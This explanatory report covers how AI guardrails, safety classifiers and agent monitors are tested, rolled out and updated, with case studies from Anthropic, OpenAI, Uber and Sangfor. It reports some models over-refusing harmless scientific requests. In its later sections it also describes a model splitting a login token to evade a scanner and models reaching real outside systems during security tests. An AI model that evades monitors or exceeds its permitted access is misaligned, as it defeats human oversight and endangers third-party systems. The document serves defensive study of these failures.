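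An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, which was too much for commercial use. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics and added training data. They also tried many pairs of cutoffs and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false blocks. On 5,000 stored conversations, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

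Because there were so few extra refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The list of topics mattered more. With a different constitution, the same method had a false block rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so the measured increase doesn't predict what a company would see after rewriting its policy.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made three changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A single "exchange classifier" now reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless alone. A first stage that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it writes. These numbers already exist, so the probe adds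 almost no computation.

| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the paper's like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Its summary of results suggests a fall of almost 90% because it compares the final 0.05%, from a month in shadow mode, with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Computation fell much more than refusals did. The last step cut it eightfold, although refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. These rates include requests that the guardrail was right to refuse, so they are not false block rates.

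The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Averaging makes a single alarming word less likely to stop a harmless answer, just as the timer on the reactor trip makes a brief spike less likely to shut down the reactor.

### Harmless work in dangerous fields

An overall refusal rate can be low even when one group of users receives most of the refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false blocks more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Tests of a guardrail against chemical weapons should therefore include many ordinary chemistry questions and count the false blocks on them separately.

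*BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, but it allowed every toxin. The only sequence it did not allow was a harmless one that contained invalid codes.

The two larger models refused toxin sequences much more often than harmless ones, so a refusal is some evidence that a sequence is hazardous, but it does not show that the model examined the sequence. The measured detection rate changed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers counted refusals as hazard warnings or excluded them. Anyone comparing two versions of such a monitor has to decide in advance how to treat refusals, as well as what cutoff to use.

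### When the guarded model changes

A probe reads the guarded model's activations, so a new version of the model can alter the probe's decisions even if nobody changes the probe. Kletz's compressor trip failed in a similar way when a filter changed what its gauge was measuring.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how 16 updates to public language models affected the probes' false block rates. They set each probe's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or cutoff. In the first group of nine comparisons, mostly between a raw model and one trained to follow instructions, the false block rate at least doubled in eight. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second group, mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in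 two of nine comparisons. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

One update in the second group, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of a Mistral model, had the opposite effect. The probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, so users would have had no reason to complain, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

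AUROC, a common quality measure, did not reveal any of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more harmless prompts then cross a fixed cutoff. If the harmless scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the cutoff is only 1.03 above the new average, and the probe flags about 15%. In Shire and Kim's worst case, AUROC barely moved, from 0.917 to 0.911.

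This casts some doubt on earlier, more reassuring findings. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm to probes, but that further training often harmed them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. But the first study judged the probes largely by AUROC, and when Shire and Kim applied its criteria to their own 18 comparisons, the criteria flagged none of them. Quantization may well be harmless, but a stable AUROC does not show that the false block rate stayed the same.

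The developer can do a better check with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts that set the original cutoff, running them through the updated model and estimating the new false block rate from the average and spread of their scores. Across the first group's models and layers, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with such a change. Choosing a new cutoff from the same stored prompts brought the false block rate back to about 1% without any new labels. The developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to find out how many the probe catches at the new cutoff.

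### What stored cases leave out

Results on a stored test set may not hold on live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the cutoffs of their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The gap would probably be wider for uses missing from WildChat, such as a new tool that feeds whole documents to the model.

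Developers can prepare for some of these uses. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) counts how many decisions flip when retrieved documents are added to the same question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a separate measure of false alarms on long, ordinary traffic, which the researchers reserved for the final test. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that reviews such guardrails, the hardest part of the Gemini work was moving from short inputs to long ones.

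Stored traffic also reflects the old guardrail's decisions. If the guardrail blocked a request before the model answered, the replay contains no answer for an output classifier to check. This matters most when the developer wants to loosen the guardrail, because the newly allowed answers do not exist yet and the developer would have to generate them with the model disconnected from users.

An offline test also runs cases only as fast as the computer can process them, so it may not reveal a problem with load. In the two-stage system, the second-stage classifier checks about 10% of exchanges and uses about 23% of the computation. If a new kind of use doubled the share of exchanges that the first stage flagged, total computation would rise by about 23%, but the second-stage classifier would have twice as much to check. Without spare capacity, its decisions would arrive late. During a two-second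 delay, a model that writes 50 tokens a second would show the user another 100, which the software cannot take back.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar fault in the connection between the classifier and the chatbot. The classifier correctly flagged a harmful answer to one tester, but the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the flag, so the tester appeared to have defeated the whole guardrail. Scoring stored answers would not have revealed this fault, because the classifier's decisions were right. To find it, the developer has to run the complete system on a harmful request and check what appears on the user's screen.

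## AI guardrails and monitors in production

Companies usually deploy a guardrail in stages after it passes offline tests. It first runs in shadow mode, then blocks messages in a limited rollout, and finally covers all traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at Uber. Uber's guardrail is a language model that reads each message to and from a customer-facing AI agent, compares it with a written list of what that agent is for, and outputs "allow" or "block".

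### From shadow mode to full use

| Stage | What the new version can do | Condition for moving on | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nothing on live traffic | It meets preset limits for security, usefulness, reliability and speed | Developers revise the draft |
| Human review | Nothing on live traffic | An independent reviewer approves it | The old version stays |
| Shadow mode | Records its decisions on a sample of live traffic | It passes an evaluation that includes its disagreements with the old version | The old version stays |
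| Limited enforcement | Blocks messages in a limited rollout | Engineers detect no regression | Engineers stop the rollout and keep or restore the old version |
| Full use | Blocks messages everywhere | | Engineers restore the old version |

The offline tests use three sets of cases: clear-cut cases, attacks and borderline requests, and samples of live traffic. A new version has to pass on all three, so catching more attacks cannot make up for blocking more ordinary customers. The test sets exclude the cases that prompted the change. If a wrongly blocked refund request led to the change, the new version will almost certainly allow that request, but that is little evidence of how it will handle other refund requests.

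Uber freezes a copy of the policy before testing and uses that same copy at every later stage, so nobody can edit it between the test and the release. It sends the policy out as configuration, as CrowdStrike did with its detection rules, but requires human review before each activation.

Shadow mode shows what share of messages a new version would block, but not how many of those blocks would be mistakes. If the new version would block 1.5% of messages and the old one blocks 1%, the new version may be catching more attacks or blocking more legitimate messages. Uber therefore has a stronger model judge a sample of messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers then settle the disagreements between the two and check a sample of the agreements, because both models can make the same mistake.

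Limited enforcement can reveal problems that shadow mode cannot. Only a real block shows whether customers rephrase, complain or leave, and whether the surrounding software carries out the guardrail's decision.

Pal and colleagues report that the guardrail has a false block rate below 1% in production and allows fewer than 2% of the messages it should block. Both figures come from the company that makes the guardrail. Under the bound for quiet trials, supporting "below 1%" for a single agent would take at least 299 checked harmless messages with no false block, or about 470 with one false block.

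On the researchers' own benchmark, the false block rate was higher, at 3.6%, perhaps because live traffic contains fewer borderline requests. The benchmark also revealed a problem with a possible update. Adding a list of forbidden topics to the list of permitted ones more than doubled the false block rate, to 8.2%, although it cut wrong approvals from 4.7% to 2.0%.

Speed also limited the choice of model. Uber wanted nine in ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. The model it chose typically took 95 milliseconds in the comparison and let through 15% of a set of general attacks. Another model let through 7% but typically took 150 milliseconds and blocked slightly more harmless requests.

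Uber also capped the length of the guardrail's input for speed. About 2.1% of production prompts exceed the cap, and the serving software rejects them without running the model. If the agent's software treats a rejection as a block, it may stop more harmless messages than the guardrail's own mistakes do. If it lets these prompts through, an attacker can avoid the check by writing a message that exceeds the cap.

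Uber's agents also share a central list of known attacks, so an entry added once takes effect for all of them. This helps when a new attack appears, but a badly worded entry could block harmless requests at every agent. Shared entries need staging at least as much as a single agent's policy does.

### Promotion rules written in advance

The people who decide whether a monitor has passed its trial are often the ones who built it, which can bias the decision. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to limit this bias by writing down the rules for promotion before looking at the trial data. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an AI agent system that produces regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the system's failures, a person reading the output had found about 70% of the errors that set off no useful alarm, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

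The new monitor looks for reports in which the system has turned an error into fluent, false content. The system once received a web error page and wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis". Five fixed rules search each report for signs such as error codes or repeated filler. If a rule finds a match, a language model reviews the report and must quote its evidence word for word. Software discards any quotation that does not appear in the report, and it ignores the model's finding of an error if no quotations remain.

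In enforcing mode, a verdict lowers the report's quality score and alerts a person. The monitor never blocks a report, so a false positive takes up someone's attention but cannot shut anything down. Moving the monitor to enforcing mode early is therefore less risky than it would be for a reactor trip or a guardrail that blocks customers' requests.

In offline tests, the rules caught all six known faults, flagged none of four sound reports and caught none of four new kinds of fault. Wu built the rules from past incidents, so they were almost certain to catch the six known faults. Four sound reports are too few to show much about false alarms, because a monitor that wrongly flagged half of all sound reports would still flag none of the four about one time in 16.

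Wu also switched off each rule in turn and checked that the fault it guards against then went uncaught. This is a low-effort version of the planted-error experiment that industrial safety logic lacks. Wu had reason to run it, having once found that 67 checks in the same system had been running empty commands for months.

The monitor's first production run in shadow mode, on 29 June, produced a false positive that would have recurred every day. About ten sources used the same star-rating field, and the rule against repeated filler flagged the repeated stars as a fault. Wu changed the rule that day to look for repeated descriptive text, then reran the offline tests. The monitor produced no verdicts in the 26 days from 30 June to 25 July.

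Wu had set three conditions for promotion:

- No systematic false positive remained unfixed.
- The monitor had either found at least one real fault or stayed quiet throughout.
- Days without a verdict cost almost nothing in calls to the language model.

The second condition allows a monitor to be promoted without any evidence that it works on live reports. Wu argues that a quiet monitor adds no noise, that waiting for a real fault could take forever, and that changing one setting returns the monitor to shadow mode. This is reasonable for a monitor that only raises alarms, but silence would be a weak basis for promoting one that can halt an agent.

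Even as evidence against false alarms, 26 quiet days only bring the 95% upper bound down to about 11% a day.

Wu switched on enforcing mode on 25 July. The planned window was 14 days, but a rule fixed in advance excluded one day and another was lost because the computer was off. In the remaining 12, the monitor again produced no verdicts. Precision is the number of correct verdicts divided by all verdicts, here zero divided by zero, so Wu reported it as undefined. Wu had promised beforehand to report a quiet window as an absence of evidence, and did not write "no false positives", which could have led readers to infer that the monitor was accurate.

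### Ten failures in the monitor itself

The monitor had ten silent failures during development and the trial. Wu recorded them the same way as failures of the monitored system.

| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor scanned three disabled jobs and never shared its scores | 5 days | An odd remark in its own report led a person to trace the data |
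| It called a complete document "truncated" because it had read only the first 2,000 characters | One report | A person checked the document |
| Preview runs saved their scores in the production record | Until an audit | Code audit |
| Automated tests wrote invented failures into the production history | About 2 months | Wu collected the data for the promotion decision |
| The launcher never loaded the setting that turns on enforcing mode | From installation | Wu checked the switch before using it |
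| Verdicts arrived after the scoring step, so they could not affect scores | 1 day | Code audit on the first enforcing day |
| The judge's confidence that a report was sound appeared as confidence that it was faulty | Caught before it affected data | The same audit |
| If the monitor could not save its report, it recorded success | Hidden until an audit | Code audit |
| It twice reported that a working duplicate filter was failing | Would have recurred daily | A person questioned the monitor's report |
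| Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it could record a day of total failure as normal | Since the new codes appeared | Code audit |

Two of these failures could have prevented the monitor's verdicts from affecting scores after its promotion from shadow to enforcing mode. The launcher ignored the mode setting, so the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode, but Wu found and fixed this before the switch. On the first day of enforcing mode, the label on reports indicated that verdicts affected the score. However, the software prepared the scoring request before adding the verdicts, so the scores were the same as they would have been in shadow mode.

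A connected monitor and a disconnected one behave identically when there is no verdict, so this fault would not have shown up however long the system ran without one. An engineer could have exposed it by feeding a report with a known error to a copy of the complete system and checking whether the report's score fell and the alert arrived.

Such a test must use realistic input. Wu later found an alert meant to fire on a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's automated test had always passed because the test's input included the phrase.

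The 26 quiet days also cover only the five rules and the language model. During the same period, on 6 and 9 July, two false reports about the duplicate filter were discovered, both from another detector in the same monitor. On 28 September, Wu found an eleventh failure. When a source produced several sections a day, the monitor had been reading only the last one, so part of the material was never checked during either window.

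By 5 October, the monitor had run in enforcing mode for 56 more recorded days without a verdict. Wu had added a sixth rule on 18 August, which, strictly speaking, restarts the count. Wu points out that fixes made after the earlier incidents may have left fewer faults to find.

This is one person's study of one small system on one computer. Wu built the monitor, labelled the test cases and judged the results, and Anthropic's Claude helped write the code and the paper. The rates would have little relevance to other systems. The failures are more useful because each is a specific mechanism that another team can look for, and Wu had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

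Later, on 22 September, a quality check in the same system discarded a correctly written analysis, and the user received only an alert. Nobody had changed the check. It compared the number of rated items with the number of input items, a ratio that had stopped making sense when the output format changed four months earlier. As with the probes that read an updated model's activations, the false block resulted from a change to the system being checked.

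### Fourteen updates in two months

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, changes its guardrail much more often than Wu's rules would allow. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated process resolved 14 of the 15 new threat scenarios that needed attention between April and June 2026. A scenario is a new way of disguising a harmful request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, or a new harmful subject, such as help with gambling. People took over one scenario, an attack in a language with little available text, after the process failed on it twice.

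Staff first confirm that a threat is real, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the process keeps mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong. It then trains a new guardrail from the original base model on all the examples kept so far. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand, and must then pass a release review. Because each version starts from the same base model, engineers can discard a bad version and return to the previous one without leftover effects.

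The automatic rule for deployment uses F1, a score that combines missed threats and false blocks:

F1 = 2 × harmful caught / (2 × harmful caught + harmless blocked + harmful missed)

A new version qualifies if it scores at least 95% on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90% on the new threat, the process generates new training data. If it scores at least 90% but still doesn't qualify, the process tries another round of training first.

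A version can pass this rule and still block enough harmless requests for customers to notice. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and the guardrail catches 490 of the harmful ones. It can also block 41 of the harmless ones (8.2%) and still score just over 95%. A separate limit on false blocks, like Uber's requirement for usefulness, would prevent this.

The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so six updates that each lost 5 points would all pass, despite a total loss of 30 points. The score for the first scenario, classical Chinese, fell only from 96.65% to 96.24% over five further updates, but a fixed minimum for every old scenario would still be a simple safeguard.

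In published results, the guardrail that Sangfor put into production in March blocked about 67% of the harmless requests in a test set of role-play prompts drawn mostly from live traffic. A version updated for role-play blocked 1.7% of them and caught about as many harmful requests. Reverting that update would have brought back the false blocks, so returning to an older version is not always safer.

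The company itself reported the result of 14 out of 15, as Uber did with its error rates, and "closed" means that a version passed the company's own tests. With only 15 scenarios, the long-run success rate could plausibly be as low as 68%.

Frequent updates also leave little time to watch each version. Fourteen updates in two months is about one every four days, and four days without an incident only lower the daily bound to 53%. If a guardrail is busy, its operators can compensate by counting requests instead of days, since reviewers may be able to check several hundred harmless requests in an afternoon. That works for common requests but not for rare ones such as a customer's end-of-month job, which may not run before the next version arrives.

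Uber changes the written policy its model reads, while Sangfor retrains the model itself. Uber's method is simpler, but it needs equally thorough testing because either kind of change can alter the verdict on any message. Its main advantage is that reviewers can read the change, whereas Sangfor's reviewers have to rely mostly on test results because nobody can read the difference between two trained models.

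### Changing monitors on long-running agents

Monitors on AI agents can interrupt work that has been running for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company added after problems with a model in limited internal use that was built to work alone for long periods. When the test environment blocked the model, it often kept looking for a workaround, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two pieces that the scanner did not recognize and rejoined them later.

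Each of those steps could look harmless to a monitor that checks one action at a time. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. When the sequence looks like an attempt to get around a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity. The replays were not exact, because the model does not make the same choices every time and engineers could not fully rebuild the original conditions. A missed action might therefore be one that did not occur in the original run, and a run might raise no alarm because the model behaved.

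Replaying only bad sessions also doesn't measure how often the monitor stops harmless work. To estimate that, engineers would have to run the monitor on sessions in which the model did nothing wrong. OpenAI restored limited access with safeguards that it describes as deliberately conservative, and has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. After several weeks, it had seen no serious circumvention. Its post does not include how often the monitor paused harmless work.

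Starting with a strict monitor makes sense when a few employees use the model and can restart their own sessions. But each later adjustment also changes live safety logic, and a looser setting could miss actions that the first one caught. Repeating the original replays after each adjustment would be an easy way to check for this.

The user who decides whether to resume wants to finish the task, and after several false alarms may stop reading the alerts closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with training environments. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Someone other than the user could also review a sample of resumed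 sessions.

In August, Anthropic adopted a stricter response for its own security tests by adding a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test does little harm because no customer is waiting for the work, but the same response on a customer's live system could leave a job half-finished.

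Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. It changed the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the monitor. Pressure trips do not have this problem, because a reactor does not learn from being stopped. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until someone reviews them by hand or a newer classifier is ready.

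### A bypass that also switched off the records

For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic kept the classifiers that block help with biological weapons from acting on conversations through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This account comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's risk report of August 2026.

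The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so no reviewer received a warning. Like the misplaced timer at Indian Point 3, the gap gave no outward sign. A routine check of the number of blocks per platform might have revealed it, since zero blocks in millions of exchanges should have seemed odd.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people deliberately attack the model. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the contractors if the search missed little.

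Engineers sometimes need to let traffic past a guardrail, for example to collect harmful answers. They could reduce the risk by switching the guardrail to shadow mode, in which it still records what it flags but doesn't block it, and by setting an end date for the bypass, as the standard for industrial plants requires.

### Halting an agent midway

Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from an old database to a new one. For each account, it locks the data so that nobody else can edit it, copies the account, deletes the original and releases the lock. If the agent is halted partway through, the state of the account and its lock depends on which steps it has completed.

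| Last step completed | What the halt leaves behind | A safe way to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the account | The data is intact, but nobody can edit it | Release the lock |
| Copy the data | Two copies exist, and the account is still locked | Delete the new copy and release the lock |
| Delete the original | Only the new copy exists, and it is still locked | Check the new copy and release the lock |

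If the halt comes during copying, the new database may contain only part of an account. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. But an agent's task often involves several systems that no single transaction covers. For example, undoing the database changes does not retract an email the agent has already sent telling the customer that the move is complete.

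A monitor that acts before each tool call, as Anthropic's does, doesn't interrupt a call that is already running, but it can still stop the task between the copy and the deletion. If a monitor evaluates actions after they start, designers also have to allow for its delay. If it takes two seconds to evaluate an action and the agent acts every half second, the agent can take about four more steps before the monitor stops it.

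Pausing a task and ending it also cause different problems. A paused agent can resume where it stopped, so pausing suits a monitor with many false alarms. But if the agent holds a lock and the user is asleep, the account may stay locked all night. Ending the task can release the lock automatically in some systems, but people may then lose track of which accounts still have two copies.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses the same problem for industrial robots, where stopping midway can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal recommends approving exit states in advance, meaning the conditions in which the robot may come to rest after it loses permission to continue. A robot holding a heavy part, for example, might have to lower it before stopping. Existing rules for machine states and valve positions may already define some exit states, but engineers should check that these rules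 cover every point at which permission could end.

For the database agent, a safe stopping state could be one where every account exists exactly once and no locks remain. The developer can then write an exit procedure for each step, like those in the table. A simple separate program should carry it out, since the monitor may have halted the agent because its next actions could not be trusted. That program needs permission only to delete copies and release locks. Gill-Lakhowal makes the related point that a safe action can still be unauthorized.

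The article also recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the result with the approved exit. Random timing can find states the designers forgot, but it takes many attempts to hit a brief one. If a dangerous state lasts for 1% of the task, engineers need 299 random halts for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They can reach the known weak points faster by also halting the agent after every step.

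All of this should be done on a copy of the database with invented customers, and the copy must have no working connection to the real database.

### When the isolation fails

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. An outside company's test environment should have been isolated from the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on this isolation as a single layer of protection.

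The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An isolation fault can go unnoticed as easily as a disabled trip, because the test appears to run normally.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access except the connection to the model itself. A single check would miss later changes to the network. The testers should read the configuration and also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment, and stop if it succeeds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and halt actions outside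 the agreed scope.

The wording of the test instructions matters too. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to treat real systems as simulated. It now recommends replacing claims about the environment with instructions such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone misconfigures the network and leaves the internet reachable.

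Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution within the permitted limits, since an agent whose target is offline may look for another target. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It has added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or looks elsewhere.

The problem also occurred at Anthropic. The company ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside systems.
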